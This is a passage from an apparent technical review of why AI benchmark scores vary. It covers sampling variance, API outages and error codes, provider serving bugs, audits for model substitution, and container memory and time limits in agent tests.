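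The abstract mentions standard deviations above 1.5 points "even at temperature 0", which is true of three of the six configurations at that temperature. The standard deviation was larger at temperature zero than at the recommended temperature in four of the six configurations, and smaller in none. A standard deviation calculated from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter, so the results do not establish that temperature zero increases the spread, but they give no sign that it reduces it.

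Bjarnason and colleagues also looked for the first token at which two attempts at the same task differed. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median position was token 5 at temperature 1 and token 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, it was token 9 at the recommended temperature and token 32 at temperature 0. The attempts were much longer, so these differences fell within the first few percent of the text, usually within the first 1%.

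Qwen3-32B, for example, wrote the same 93 tokens of reasoning in two attempts at temperature zero on a task from Django, a tool for building websites. It then continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" in one attempt and "Let me check the Django source code" in the other. In the first attempt it searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and broke the program. In the second it searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

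An early difference in wording does not usually change the outcome. In five attempts at each task, DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym could be expected to solve 15.5% of the tasks every time and 52.9% at least once. The outcome would therefore vary on about 37% of the tasks and stay the same on the other 63%, even though the wording of the attempts diverged almost immediately.

### Does temperature zero give the same average score?

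Temperature can change the average score as well as the spread. DeepSWE-preview scored 11 points lower at temperature zero than at its recommended temperature in nano-agent, and 15 points lower in R2E-Gym. Devstral-2 scored about the same at both temperatures.

Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) tested how temperature affects scores on *M-GATE*, which measures how well models detect grammatical errors and translate in 30 languages. They compared one run at temperature zero with the average of three runs at the default temperature, using five models and about 600 items per model for each task.

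A small study can miss a real difference between two settings, so failing to find one is weak evidence that the settings are the same. Burkert and colleagues instead used an equivalence test, which requires evidence that any difference is small. They declared two settings equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lay within five points of zero on a 100-point scale.

Four of the five models passed on each task. On grammar, for example, GPT-5.4 scored 0.1 points lower at the default temperature than at temperature zero, with an interval from 2.3 points lower to 2.1 points higher. DeepSeek V4 Flash failed on grammar, scoring 3.4 points lower at the default temperature, and Qwen 3.6 Max failed on translation, scoring 4.0 points lower.

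Five points is a wide margin for comparing leading models. Grok 4.3 passed on translation even though its default-temperature score was between 2.0 and 4.6 points lower, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. The test also compares only averages, so a model can pass while many of its individual answers change.

Temperature may have mattered so much more for DeepSWE-preview because an agent on SWE-bench Verified takes many steps, while *M-GATE* items need only a short response. However, Devstral-2 showed no such effect on the same long tasks. Evaluators who want to use temperature zero need to check its effect on the model they are testing.

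### What makes the spread large

The number of items and their difficulty account for much of the spread between runs. An item that the model always gets right or always gets wrong adds nothing to the spread, while an item with a 50% chance of success adds the most. The following table gives the standard deviation that chance alone would produce if the items were independent and all had the same chance of success.

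| Chance of success on each item | 30 items | 100 items | 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.1 points | 5.0 points | 2.2 points |
| 80% (or 20%) | 7.3 points | 4.0 points | 1.8 points |
| 95% (or 5%) | 4.0 points | 2.2 points | 1.0 point |

Real tests mix easy and hard items, so their scores vary less between runs than the table shows for the same average score. DeepSWE-preview scored 34.4% on 500 tasks. If all the tasks were equally hard for it, the standard deviation between runs would be 2.1 points, but the measured figure was 1.5.

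Scores vary most on small tests in practice too. The developers of Jais 3, an Arabic-centred model family, ran each of their models three times on every test. *Jais 3* (2026) reports that almost 90% of the results varied by less than a point. The most variable test, with 100 questions, had an average standard deviation of 3.1 points.

Competition mathematics tests are even shorter. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models with 20 seeds on tests including AIME'24, which has 30 problems, and AMC'23, which has 40. It reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The upper end seems too high, because the standard deviation on a 30-problem test cannot exceed 9.1 points if the results on each problem vary independently. The paper may have given the difference between the highest and lowest scores instead.

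GPT-5's steady results in the study by Cunha and Macedo fit the bottom row of the table. GPT-5 produced 247, 251 and 246 valid test cases in three runs, out of 258 requested each time. Some errors recurred in every run. One requirement said that a professor cannot teach colleagues, and in all three runs GPT-5 took "colleagues" to mean all other professors, which led to nine of the 30 invalid test cases. More runs would not have revealed this misunderstanding, because an error that recurs in every run causes no variation between runs.

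Scores also tend to vary more between runs when responses are long. Atil and colleagues found that repeated runs of the same model agreed less often on tasks with longer responses, and more often on tasks where the model was more accurate. Rounding differences can explain the effect of length at temperature zero. When sampling is on, two responses usually diverge within a few tokens, so the effect is harder to isolate.

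*Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B scored 43.8%, 47.5% and 42.9% on AIME 2024 with three different seeds. Each score is an average over eight attempts at each problem, and the model wrote about 18,000 tokens per response. Even with this averaging, chance could produce a standard deviation of up to 3.2 points on 30 problems, so the differences between these scores need not come from the length of the responses.

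Agents show the largest reported swings. On an expense reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. A Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. An early step changes what the agent sees next, so one mistake can spoil the rest of the task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but carried them out in different orders, and that consistency was hardest to achieve in the final results.

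Large swings on single tasks can make the total score vary too. *AgentSWE* (2026) evaluated the same starting agent four or five times on each of five tests. The standard deviation of its scores ranged from 4.5 points on τ³ to 20.8 on PinchBench, with 7.8 on OSWorld and 14.5 on TerminalBench. These figures are imprecise because there were so few repetitions, but most are far above those for SWE-bench Verified. The OSWorld figure is more than four times the 1.8 points that *cua-speedrun* measured for GPT-6 Astra on a selection of OSWorld tasks. One agent's spread may therefore be a poor guide to another's on the same test.

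The grader can also add variation. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) ran the 95 tasks of LiveMCPBench, a test of online tool use, 23 times in the same configuration. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, a difference of 18 tasks, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. The grading model wrote new marking criteria for every task in each run, so the same work could pass in one run and fail in another. If tasks passed or failed independently of one another, the standard deviation at that average score would be at most 4.7 points, even with the grader's variation included. The excess is small enough to be a coincidence, but something such as an unavailable tool may also have affected many tasks in the same run.

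## How often do model services fail, and in what ways?

Most of the variation described so far comes from complete responses. A run can also lose responses because the model's service fails, or collect them from a faulty service. Some failures return an error code, while others return HTTP status code 200, the same code as a normal response.

| Failure | What the harness receives |
|---|---|
| Rate limit | Code 429 |
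| Server error | Code 500 |
| Overload | Often code 503, sometimes 429 or 500 |
| Timeout | Code 408 or 504, or nothing before the harness stops waiting |
| Empty response | Code 200 with no text |
| Truncated response | Code 200 with unfinished text |
| Ignored setting | Code 200 with a normal response, generated under a different setting |
| Degraded or substituted model | Code 200 with a normal-looking response that is more likely to be wrong |

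A harness can easily detect error codes and timeouts. It can find empty responses by checking for text, and most truncated ones by reading the stop reason. An ignored setting or a degraded model usually leaves no trace in a single response, so the evaluator has to compare many responses with those from a server they trust. (A test machine that runs out of memory or time can also end an attempt, but that is not a failure of the model service.)

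### What error codes reveal

*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) classified 156 severe incidents on Microsoft's model-serving platform between April and June 2025.

| Code | Usual meaning | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | Internal server error | 115 (74%) |
| 408 | Request timeout | 16 (10%) |
| 503 | Service unavailable | 14 (9%) |
| 429 | Too many requests | 5 (3%) |
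| 424 | Another service that the request needed had failed | 5 (3%) |
| 504 | Timeout between servers | 1 (1%) |

About 60% of the incidents began in the inference engine, the software that runs the model. Of these, 40% were timeouts and 29% were shortages of memory or other resources. Another 20% of all incidents came from infrastructure problems such as faulty machines, and 16% came from mistakes in a model's configuration.

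The error code does not reliably indicate the cause of a failure. In one case, a burst of traffic overloaded the servers, and customers received a mixture of 429 errors, server errors and timeouts. In another, the front end stopped waiting for long requests and returned code 408, but the servers behind it finished the responses, so a harness would have recorded a timeout for an item that the model had answered.

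The study counts incidents and gives the share of requests that failed only for one customer's timeouts, which fell from 2.72% of requests in February 2025 to 0.47% in March. In between, Microsoft introduced measures to keep long connections active, such as sending the response piece by piece. At those rates, a 500-item test with one request per item would have about 14 timeouts before the change and two after it. Ranganathan and colleagues report similar improvements for other customers but do not give the numbers.

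### Outages and availability

Providers' status pages show availability, the percentage of time that a service was working. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* lists the figures for the 90 days to early September 2026. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) gives an earlier figure for Claude's API.

| Service | 90 days ending | Reported availability | Equivalent downtime |
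|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's APIs | early September 2026 | 99.94% | 1.3 hours |
| ChatGPT | early September 2026 | 99.64% | 7.8 hours |
| Claude API | early September 2026 | 99.5% | 10.8 hours |
| claude.ai | early September 2026 | 99.4% | 13.0 hours |
| Claude API | late April 2026 | 99.05% | 20.5 hours |

Runtime's *As AI adoption surges, AI uptime remains a big problem* describes both OpenAI and Anthropic as struggling to keep uptime above 99% in 2025. The three largest cloud companies averaged about 99.97% in 2024.

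User reports suggest that disruption increased between early 2025 and early 2026. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* covers an analysis of data from Downdetector, a website where people report problems with online services. The analysis counted the days on which a service received more than ten times its own median number of daily reports. Across four major AI apps, there were six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them for Claude. Part of the increase may reflect user growth, because a service with more users receives more reports about an outage of the same severity.

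Availability also depends on how the provider counts partial outages, which affect only some users. Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, explain that companies such as OpenAI count a minute of partial outage as 0.3 minutes:

$$\text{availability} = 1 - \frac{\text{major outage minutes} + 0.3 \times \text{partial outage minutes}}{\text{total minutes}}$$

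Chu and colleagues recorded 25 outages of Anthropic's API between July 2023 and August 2024. All were partial, and they lasted 1,675 minutes in total. The discount for partial outages reduces this to 502 minutes, which gives an availability of 99.92% over the period. Without the discount, availability was 99.72%, which is what an evaluator would have experienced if every request they sent during the outages had failed.

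In its incident record *Elevated error rate for Responses API* (2026), OpenAI warns that its figures combine all subscription tiers, models and types of error, so an individual customer's availability may differ. An evaluator also cannot tell from these figures how often their own account will hit a rate limit, or how often a long request will outlast the harness's time limit.

Status pages can also lag behind events. During a ChatGPT outage in April 2024, user reports began to rise at about 17:30, but OpenAI's record starts at 17:56. Notebookcheck describes the same pattern on 3 September 2026, when ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages within a few hours.

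Outages are concentrated in time, so an evaluator cannot use a service's availability to predict how many items a run will lose. At 99.5% availability, most one-hour runs will encounter no outage, instead of each losing about one request in 200. But one of the Claude incidents on 3 September lasted nearly three hours and affected at least seven models. A run that started during it could have lost many items, and immediate retries might have failed too.

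### Failures recorded in published tests

Ariel and Laban (2026), in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, gave 18 models 230 requests each for advice, such as what to do first after losing a job. Of the 4,140 expected responses, six (0.14%) were lost to what the paper calls generation failures, which is too few to affect most comparisons between models. That count would not include requests that failed at first but succeeded on a retry.

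Ricci (2026) also published the retries from *Age of LLM*, a test in which two models play a strategy game against each other. The models must send their moves in JSON, a structured text format that programs can read. Fifteen models played 54 matches through three services that each give access to many models. If a request timed out, returned an error or produced JSON that the game could not read, the software tried again, with a limit of three attempts per move.

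| Model | Timeouts | API errors | Unreadable JSON | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo 2.5 Pro | 14 | 8 | 14 | 36 |
| MiniMax M3 | 19 | 3 | 6 | 28 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 1 | 0 | 24 | 25 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 0 | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| Other 11 models | 5 | 8 | 11 | 24 |
| All | 39 | 19 | 79 | 137 |

Four models account for more than 80% of the 137 failures, and five had none. Only 58 of the failures were service errors, such as timeouts and API errors. The other 79 were responses in the wrong format, which may be the model's own mistake. Evaluators who retry such responses give the model another chance at something the test was meant to measure.

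The matches lasted 18.3 turns on average, with one move per player per turn, so there were roughly 2,000 moves. About 5% of them (108) needed at least one retry. Only two, both by MiMo 2.5 Pro, failed on all three attempts, and the software then paused the match and restarted the move. Ricci's saved match files leave out these pauses, so they understate the failures on those two moves. A log of only the final responses would have shown no failures.

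### Epoch AI's comparison of providers

The choice of provider can make a much larger difference. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests of new models, measured this with open models, which any company can download and serve. It tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B at three levels of reasoning effort, Kimi K2 0905 Instruct, Kimi K2 Thinking, Qwen3 235B-A22B Instruct 2507, and GLM-4.6. OpenRouter paid for the requests sent through its platform, but Epoch kept editorial control.

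Epoch ran each model on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, through a range of providers. It kept everything else constant and averaged the scores of four runs. The harness retried failed requests up to three times and counted the item as wrong if there was still an error. Epoch also ran GLM-4.6 on the retail part of tau-bench, in which one model acts as a customer service agent and another plays the customer. The same provider served both roles.

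Scores differed between providers for every model, though by varying amounts. Epoch traced the errors to several causes.

| Problem | Providers that Epoch names |
|---|---|
| Rate-limit errors, especially with GLM-4.6 through OpenRouter | Mainly Fireworks (through OpenRouter), GMICloud, Mancer, Parasail, DeepInfra, SiliconFlow |
| Empty or truncated responses, even though the model had not reached the token limit | AtlasCloud, Mancer, Fireworks (through OpenRouter) |
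| A lower token limit than the provider advertised, even when the request set a higher one | SiliconFlow, Friendly, Cerebras |
| A token limit too low for the test, which led Epoch to drop the provider | Novita, SiliconFlow and Cerebras, for GPT-OSS 120B |
| A reasoning-effort setting that did not reach the provider correctly from OpenRouter | Amazon Bedrock, for GPT-OSS |
| A few responses that took longer than the harness's ten-minute limit | None |
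| Rare responses in which the model repeated itself until it reached the token limit | None |

GPT-OSS 120B needs a limit of more than 32,000 tokens per response for a proper test on GPQA Diamond, because a lower limit would cut off some of its responses. Amazon Bedrock did not receive the effort setting correctly, which was harder to notice because every response could look normal. The sign of a problem was that GPT-OSS performed equally well at all three effort levels, so an evaluator who tested only the highest level would have had no reason to suspect one.

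Rate limits substantially lowered the affected providers' scores. Suppose a model answers 80% of the questions correctly, but a tenth of its attempts still end in a rate-limit error after all retries. If the errors fall on random questions and count as wrong answers, its score drops to 72%. The loss also depends on the evaluator, since a harness that sends requests more slowly will hit fewer limits.

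Differences of a few points may be due to chance. When Epoch tried several prompts and temperatures with GPT-OSS, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but with only 198 questions the differences were not statistically significant. Scores also varied within that range when the set-up stayed the same.

Providers did noticeably worse with GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, than with the more established Qwen3. Epoch explains that new models often have serving bugs at release, which developers and providers fix over time. Evaluators therefore have the least reliable services when demand for scores is highest.

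Epoch uses a different rule on its public benchmarking hub, where it makes sure that no errors remain before it reports a score, except in what it calls pathological cases. Counting errors as wrong made sense in the experiment because Epoch wanted to measure the providers, and an unreliable provider deserves a lower score. People use the hub to compare models, and the same rule there would lower a model's score because of a fault in the provider's servers.

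### When the serving software breaks the model

A model can perform badly without any error code, as happened with Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K2 is meant for agents, which call tools to do things such as search the web or run a program. For each call, the model writes the tool's name and inputs in JSON, following a schema that specifies the allowed fields.

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how a contributor ran a Moonshot model on vLLM 0.11.0, using Moonshot's test set of 4,000 requests. On Moonshot's own API, the model had made 1,286 tool calls, all of which followed the schema. On vLLM, it produced only 218 usable calls. Most of the other responses were ordinary text with a normal stop reason, so a harness would have recorded the missing tool calls as the model's behavior rather than as a service failure.

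The main cause was a missing setting. Before a chat model replies, the serving software has to add a marker to the prompt to show that the user's turn is over and the model's has begun. Kimi K2 needed a particular setting for this, but vLLM discarded it because a security rule allowed only settings that the model's files declared explicitly. Without the marker, the model continued the conversation as plain text instead of replying.

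There were two smaller faults. vLLM converted empty messages into a form that the model's prompt template could not handle, and its tool-call parser rejected calls with an unusual identifier. After Moonshot updated the model's files, the number of usable calls rose to 1,007 out of 1,325.

Most of the remaining errors were calls to tools that the request had not offered. Moonshot's API has a safeguard that prevents the model from generating such calls, but vLLM had none. In this final test, 3,997 of the 4,000 requests completed successfully, but 24% of the tool calls were unusable, a problem that a monitor counting only completed requests would have missed.

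Moonshot AI had already built a public check for such faults, the *K2 Vendor Verifier*, which sends the same 4,000 requests to each provider and measures schema accuracy and trigger similarity. Schema accuracy is the share of tool calls that follow the schema. Trigger similarity measures how closely the provider's model matches Moonshot's own API in which requests lead to a tool call. It is an F1 score, which combines the share of the provider's calls that the official API also made with the share of the official API's calls that the provider also made. Some results for Kimi K2 0905 from November 2025 follow.

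| Provider | Tool calls | Schema accuracy | Trigger similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI (official) | 1,274 | 100% | – |
| DeepInfra | 1,365 | 100% | at least 80% |
| Together | 1,266 | 72.0% | at least 80% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 100% | 69.5% |
| Nebius | 644 | 84.5% | 50.6% |

Groq's calls all followed the schema, but its model called tools on a noticeably different set of requests from the official API. Together's model called tools on much the same requests as the official API, but more than a quarter of its calls were unusable. Results from the same provider also varied by model. On the same day, DeepInfra had a schema accuracy of 100% for this model and 86.9% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

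Even the official API's results vary between runs, because the model samples its tokens. When Moonshot repeated the test on its own service, trigger similarity averaged 84% and fell as low as 82.7%. A score of 82% could therefore reflect sampling rather than a fault, so Moonshot accepts any provider that scores above 80%.

The schema results reflect the serving software more than the model's abilities. Six of the 16 entries, including Moonshot's own tests of vLLM and SGLang, had accuracies between 72% and 76%, so the providers in that group were probably running similar software without the extra safeguard. Moonshot has a commercial interest in the comparison because it sells access to the API used as the standard.

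Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a later version of the check that covers more kinds of fault. The new version first tests whether a provider enforces the correct temperature and top-p, because Moonshot had traced many reports of odd scores to incorrect sampling settings. It then tests image input, long mathematical responses, tool calls and coding. The long responses can reveal errors in how intermediate results are stored, or damage from low numerical precision, that short tests would miss. The full set of tests takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

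Closed models may also run with settings other than those requested. Ricci asked for high reasoning effort from all 15 models in *Age of LLM* but could not confirm that every provider applied it. Some services may ignore the setting or replace it with a default, and they do not document which they do.

### Three bugs at Anthropic

A developer's own service can also degrade a model. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three bugs that intermittently lowered the quality of Claude's responses between August and early September 2025. The first sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers with the wrong configuration, affecting 0.8% of them at the start and 16% at its peak. The second occasionally made Claude choose tokens that did not fit the context, such as Thai characters in an English response. The third was a fault in the software that selects the most likely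 tokens.

About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one request go to the wrong kind of server. Routing was "sticky", so once a user's request had gone to such a server, their later requests were likely to go there too. An affected evaluator could have repeated a run several times and got consistently poor results, with an average that looked precise but was too low.

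Users started complaining in August, but the problem at first looked like normal variation, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Anthropic's incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company had found the causes and put fixes in place by 12 September. Anthropic denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand, the time of day or server load. Whatever the cause, an evaluation score from those weeks may reflect a faulty service, and evaluators could not tell from the log.

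The fault can also lie in a product built around the model. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a month of complaints to three changes that affected Claude Code and two related products. The API was unaffected, so two evaluators testing the same model in the same week could have got different results because one used Claude Code and the other the API.

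### Comparing a provider with a reference server

Users of open models can set up their own server and compare providers with it. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and services, does this regularly. According to its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology*, the company runs each model on its own hardware with the developer's recommended settings, and gives the same tests to every provider's endpoint (the address to which a program sends its requests).

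| Test | What it measures | Items | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL v4-500 | Tool calls | 500 | 3 |
| HLE-250 | Hard academic questions | 250 | 10 |
| AA-LCR-25 | Questions about long documents | 25 | 25 |

Each test can expose different faults. Poor handling of tool schemas affects the first, low token limits and reduced precision affect the second, and shortened prompts and empty responses affect the third. The index is the average of the three scores, each as a percentage of the reference server's score:

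$$\text{index} = \frac{100}{3}\left(\frac{a_1}{r_1} + \frac{a_2}{r_2} + \frac{a_3}{r_3}\right)$$

Here $a$ is the endpoint's accuracy on a test and $r$ is the reference server's. An endpoint that scores 95%, 90% and 100% of the reference on the three tests would have an index of 95.

Artificial Analysis also calculates a 95% confidence interval from the variation between runs, including the reference server's own variation. It reports a significant difference only if the whole interval lies above or below 100%. One test in the index has just 25 questions, so this rule helps keep a few unlucky answers from counting against a provider. However, an interval that includes 100% does not prove that the endpoint works correctly, because a small fault may be hard to distinguish from chance.

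When a test has several runs from the same date, Artificial Analysis uses the one with the fewest failed tasks. This reduces the effect of a temporary outage, but it makes an unreliable endpoint look better than it would to a customer who ran the test once. The results are dated because providers can change their software or settings at any time.

### Is it the right model?

A provider could save money by answering some requests with a cheaper model than the one the customer is paying for. The customer sees only text, and responses vary even when the model stays the same. Researchers have therefore developed statistical tests for differences across many responses.

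*One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that an early study compared samples of text from commercial endpoints with samples from the original Llama models and found that a third of the endpoints deviated. An endpoint can deviate without the provider cheating, because a different temperature, a hidden system prompt (instructions that the provider adds to every request) or a penalty for repeated words also changes the text.

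*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to separate such legitimate differences from substitution. The auditor runs their own copy of the named model and uses it to measure how surprising each token in a response is. The surprisal of a token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave it. A token with a 50% chance has a surprisal of 0.69, and one with a 1% chance has 4.61. The score for a whole response is

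$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

where $s_t$ is the surprisal of the token at position $t$, $H_t$ is the average surprisal that the model would produce there, and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance. Responses from the right model should usually have scores near zero.

A provider that uses a higher temperature will raise the scores of all its responses. The method therefore finds the temperature at which the batch's scores add up to roughly zero. A substitute model's responses tend to stand out even after this adjustment, so the auditor counts the responses that score above 3. The auditor flags the endpoint if this count is higher than the named model's count under any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

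The company tested the method on 26 endpoints that it considered honest, based on their documentation and a short check of their settings. With 200 requests per audit, no endpoint had a false alarm rate above 6.9%. The researchers then simulated providers that replaced 10% of responses, using several substitute models and two types of request. In 13 of 16 cases, the audit detected the substitution at least 69% of the time. Two earlier tests, recalibrated to tolerate the same legitimate configurations, detected none of the substitutions they were tried on. The researchers had adapted both tests for the comparison, so the original versions may perform differently in other conditions.

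The hardest substitute to detect was an older model of the same size. When Qwen3.6-27B, served from its developer's own platform, replaced Qwen3.8-27B in longer responses, the audit never detected a 10% substitution and detected a 25% substitution only 7% of the time. When another provider served the same older model, the detection rates were 69% and 98%.

A provider can also serve the right model at lower numerical precision. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) examined a 4-bit version of a small Qwen model that was originally 16-bit. Whether the audit could detect the change depended on the model and on the auditor's questions. *API-TAIL* accepts some reductions in precision as legitimate, so an endpoint can pass its audit while running at lower precision than the developer used in its own tests. *API-TAIL* also requires a copy of the model, so it cannot audit closed models such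 as Claude and GPT-6.

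## When an agent runs out of time or memory, whose failure is it?

When a model works as an agent, an attempt can fail even if every request to the model succeeds. The agent installs software, edits files and runs programs in a container on the evaluator's machines, which has its own limits and faults. Terminal-Bench, a widely used test of such agents, includes jobs such as speeding up a database query or setting up a web server. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) likens each task to a timed exam. Each task consists of an instruction, a container with the necessary files, a known correct solution, grading code that runs after the agent stops, and limits on processors, memory and time.

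Some containers are faulty. The AI company Z.ai found that Terminal-Bench 2.0's containers lacked a small utility program, and that Anthropic's Claude Code crashed without it. In another task, builds that ran in parallel on too many processor cores ran out of memory. Buchanan and colleagues report that Z.ai's repairs to the containers raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%, with no change to the model or the instructions.

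### What extra memory does to a score

Anthropic ran into a related problem when its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of which had nothing to do with the model's ability. The software that runs containers guarantees each one a certain amount of memory and kills it if it reaches a hard limit. Anthropic had set both the guarantee and the limit to the figure in each task's specification, so a program that briefly exceeded that figure could end the attempt. The service behind the leaderboard tolerated brief excesses.

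*Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (Gian Segato, Anthropic, February 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic ran the same Claude model in the same harness on the same tasks under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the specification to no cap.

| Change in resources | Infrastructure errors | Score |
|---|---|---|
| From the specification to three times the specification | 5.8% to 2.1% | Up about 2 points, within the range of chance |
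| From three times the specification to no cap | 2.1% to 0.5% | Up almost 4 points |
| From the specification to no cap | 5.8% to 0.5% | Up 6 points |

The first increase in resources mostly removed spurious crashes. Errors fell by 3.7 points, but the score rose by less, because most of the attempts that crashed under strict limits would have failed anyway. Leaving crashed attempts out of the denominator can therefore inflate the score. For example, if 60 of 100 attempts pass and 6 crash, dropping the crashes gives a score of 63.8%. The true figure is closer to 60% if most of the crashed attempts would have failed.

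Beyond three times the specified memory, the extra memory began to help the agent solve more tasks. Errors fell by only 1.6 points, so even if every attempt that avoided an error had passed, that would explain less than half of the 4-point rise in tasks solved. Anthropic's explanation for the rest is that agents could now use memory-intensive approaches, such as installing large packages or running heavy test suites.

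One Terminal-Bench task asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some models begin by installing Python's standard data science packages. This works with plenty of memory, but under tight limits the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch with Python's built-in tools, which needs far less memory. The memory limit therefore favours one approach over another, and a score is hard to interpret unless the limit is reported with it.

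The effect went in the same direction for other Claude models, though its size varied. It was smaller on SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 SWE-bench problems ten times each at several memory settings, and the score was 1.54 points higher with five times the standard memory than with the standard amount.

Anthropic recommends specifying the guaranteed resources and the kill limit separately, and setting them so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than chance would produce. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a kill limit of three times the specification met that condition (p = 0.40). Noise could still hide a real difference of a point or two, so this result doesn't prove that the two settings are equally hard. Anthropic also advises being sceptical of leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points unless the set-ups are documented and match.

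In some tests, running out of memory is plainly the agent's failure. In *Accelerate Bench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents eight hours to make scientific programs run faster with a fixed number of processor cores and amount of memory. Working within those limits is the point of the task, so an attempt that runs out of memory or time counts. If the model's API or the test's infrastructure stops an attempt without a valid result, a new attempt replaces it.

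### How often time runs out

Time limits seem to end many more attempts than memory limits do. Buchanan and colleagues tested 19 combinations of model and harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and on version 2.1, a repaired edition they helped produce. On version 2.1, more than half of all failed attempts ended in a timeout. Timeouts accounted for 68% of failures in Claude Code and 18% in Google's Gemini CLI, but the two harnesses ran different models, so the harness alone does not explain the difference.

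These figures cover only passes, completed wrong answers and agent timeouts. The researchers filtered out everything else, about 27% of the original attempts, as infrastructure failures, such as provider interruptions, login errors, crashed containers and timeouts during set-up. If those attempts had counted as wrong, an agent that scored 60% on the rest would have scored about 44%.

The 27% is much higher than Anthropic's 5.8%, but it includes failures of the model service and the test software as well as the container. The filter keeps an agent in the results if it runs out of time, but may drop it if its program uses enough memory to crash the container.

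Buchanan and colleagues extended the time limits to as much as 32 times their original length to find out how many tasks the agents could have solved with more time. With the standard limits, GPT 5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex harness than in Terminus-2, the harness that comes with Terminal-Bench. With the longest limits, the gap closed. GPT 5.4 was just as capable in Terminus-2 but took longer to finish, so its score under the standard limits understated its ability. For GPT 5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5.

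Few timeouts remained at the longest time limits, except among small models, so agents failed most of the unsolved tasks for other reasons. Extra time helps only when the limit is what stops the agent. *AgentTime* (2026), which measured whether agents can work for a requested period, reports that more time rarely changed the score. One exception was a computer-use task on which Anthropic's Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for 60.

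### Is speed part of the task?

The argument for counting a timeout against the agent is that a time limit helps define how hard a task is. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) compares an agent given extra time to a student who may do better in an exam with more time. The company OpenBlock Labs had submitted a score that appeared to put its agent, OB-1, at the top of the leaderboard, but it had allowed the agent 30 minutes for every task, when most tasks had a limit of five minutes. The change lengthened the limit for 75 tasks and shortened it for three.

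The Terminal-Bench team removed the score, and OpenBlock Labs resubmitted with the correct limits. OB-1 came first again, but without the second submission nobody could have known that the extra time had not decided its rank.

A benchmark can also test speed. *TML-Bench* (2026) gives agents 4, 10 or 20 minutes to build a model that makes predictions from a table of data. The shortest limit tests whether an agent can quickly produce a reasonable first attempt, and the longest tests whether it can improve on that attempt. An agent needs to know the limit to plan its work sensibly, so in version 3.0 Terminal-Bench began telling agents how long they had.

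The argument against blaming the model for a timeout is that an agent's speed depends partly on the provider. If an agent solves a task with 100 requests to the model and each takes 5 seconds, it finishes in a little over eight minutes, within a ten-minute limit. If the provider's servers are busy and each request takes 8 seconds, the same 100 requests take more than 13 minutes and the attempt fails, even though the model has written the same text.

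Anthropic has noticed its pass rates changing with the time of day, probably because API response times vary with traffic, but it has not measured the effect. A provider can avoid this by reserving hardware for its own tests, but outside evaluators usually cannot. A model's developer may therefore get a better score than an independent tester using the same harness and limits. *cua-speedrun*, which measures how fast agents operate a computer, warns in its appendix that its times reflect API conditions on the day of testing, which providers can later change.

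An agent may also fail because a task's limits are too low, in which case the failure is weak evidence about the agent's ability. Contributors to Terminal-Bench 2.0 set each task's limits from the resources they had used themselves. Terminal-Bench (2026) later found eight tasks whose limits on time, memory or other resources were too low for at least one valid approach to finish consistently.

Whether a timeout should count as the agent's failure depends on what the evaluator is comparing. A business choosing an agent will have to put up with the provider's delays, so it has good reason to count the timeouts they cause. A researcher comparing models has no such reason, because the same model could pass next week on a less busy server.

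### Clocks that stop

An evaluator can keep a time limit and still remove some of the provider's influence by not counting certain delays. UK AISI's *Setting Limits* explains that the time limit in its Inspect tool covers all elapsed time, while the working limit excludes time spent on failed requests, waiting to retry and queuing for shared resources. Its example combines a working limit of 10 minutes with a time limit of 30 minutes, so that an attempt with long waits still ends eventually.

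Inspect's working limit does not correct for a slow server, because it counts the full duration of each successful request. For some providers, Inspect cannot separate retries inside the provider's own software from the successful request, so it counts those retries too.

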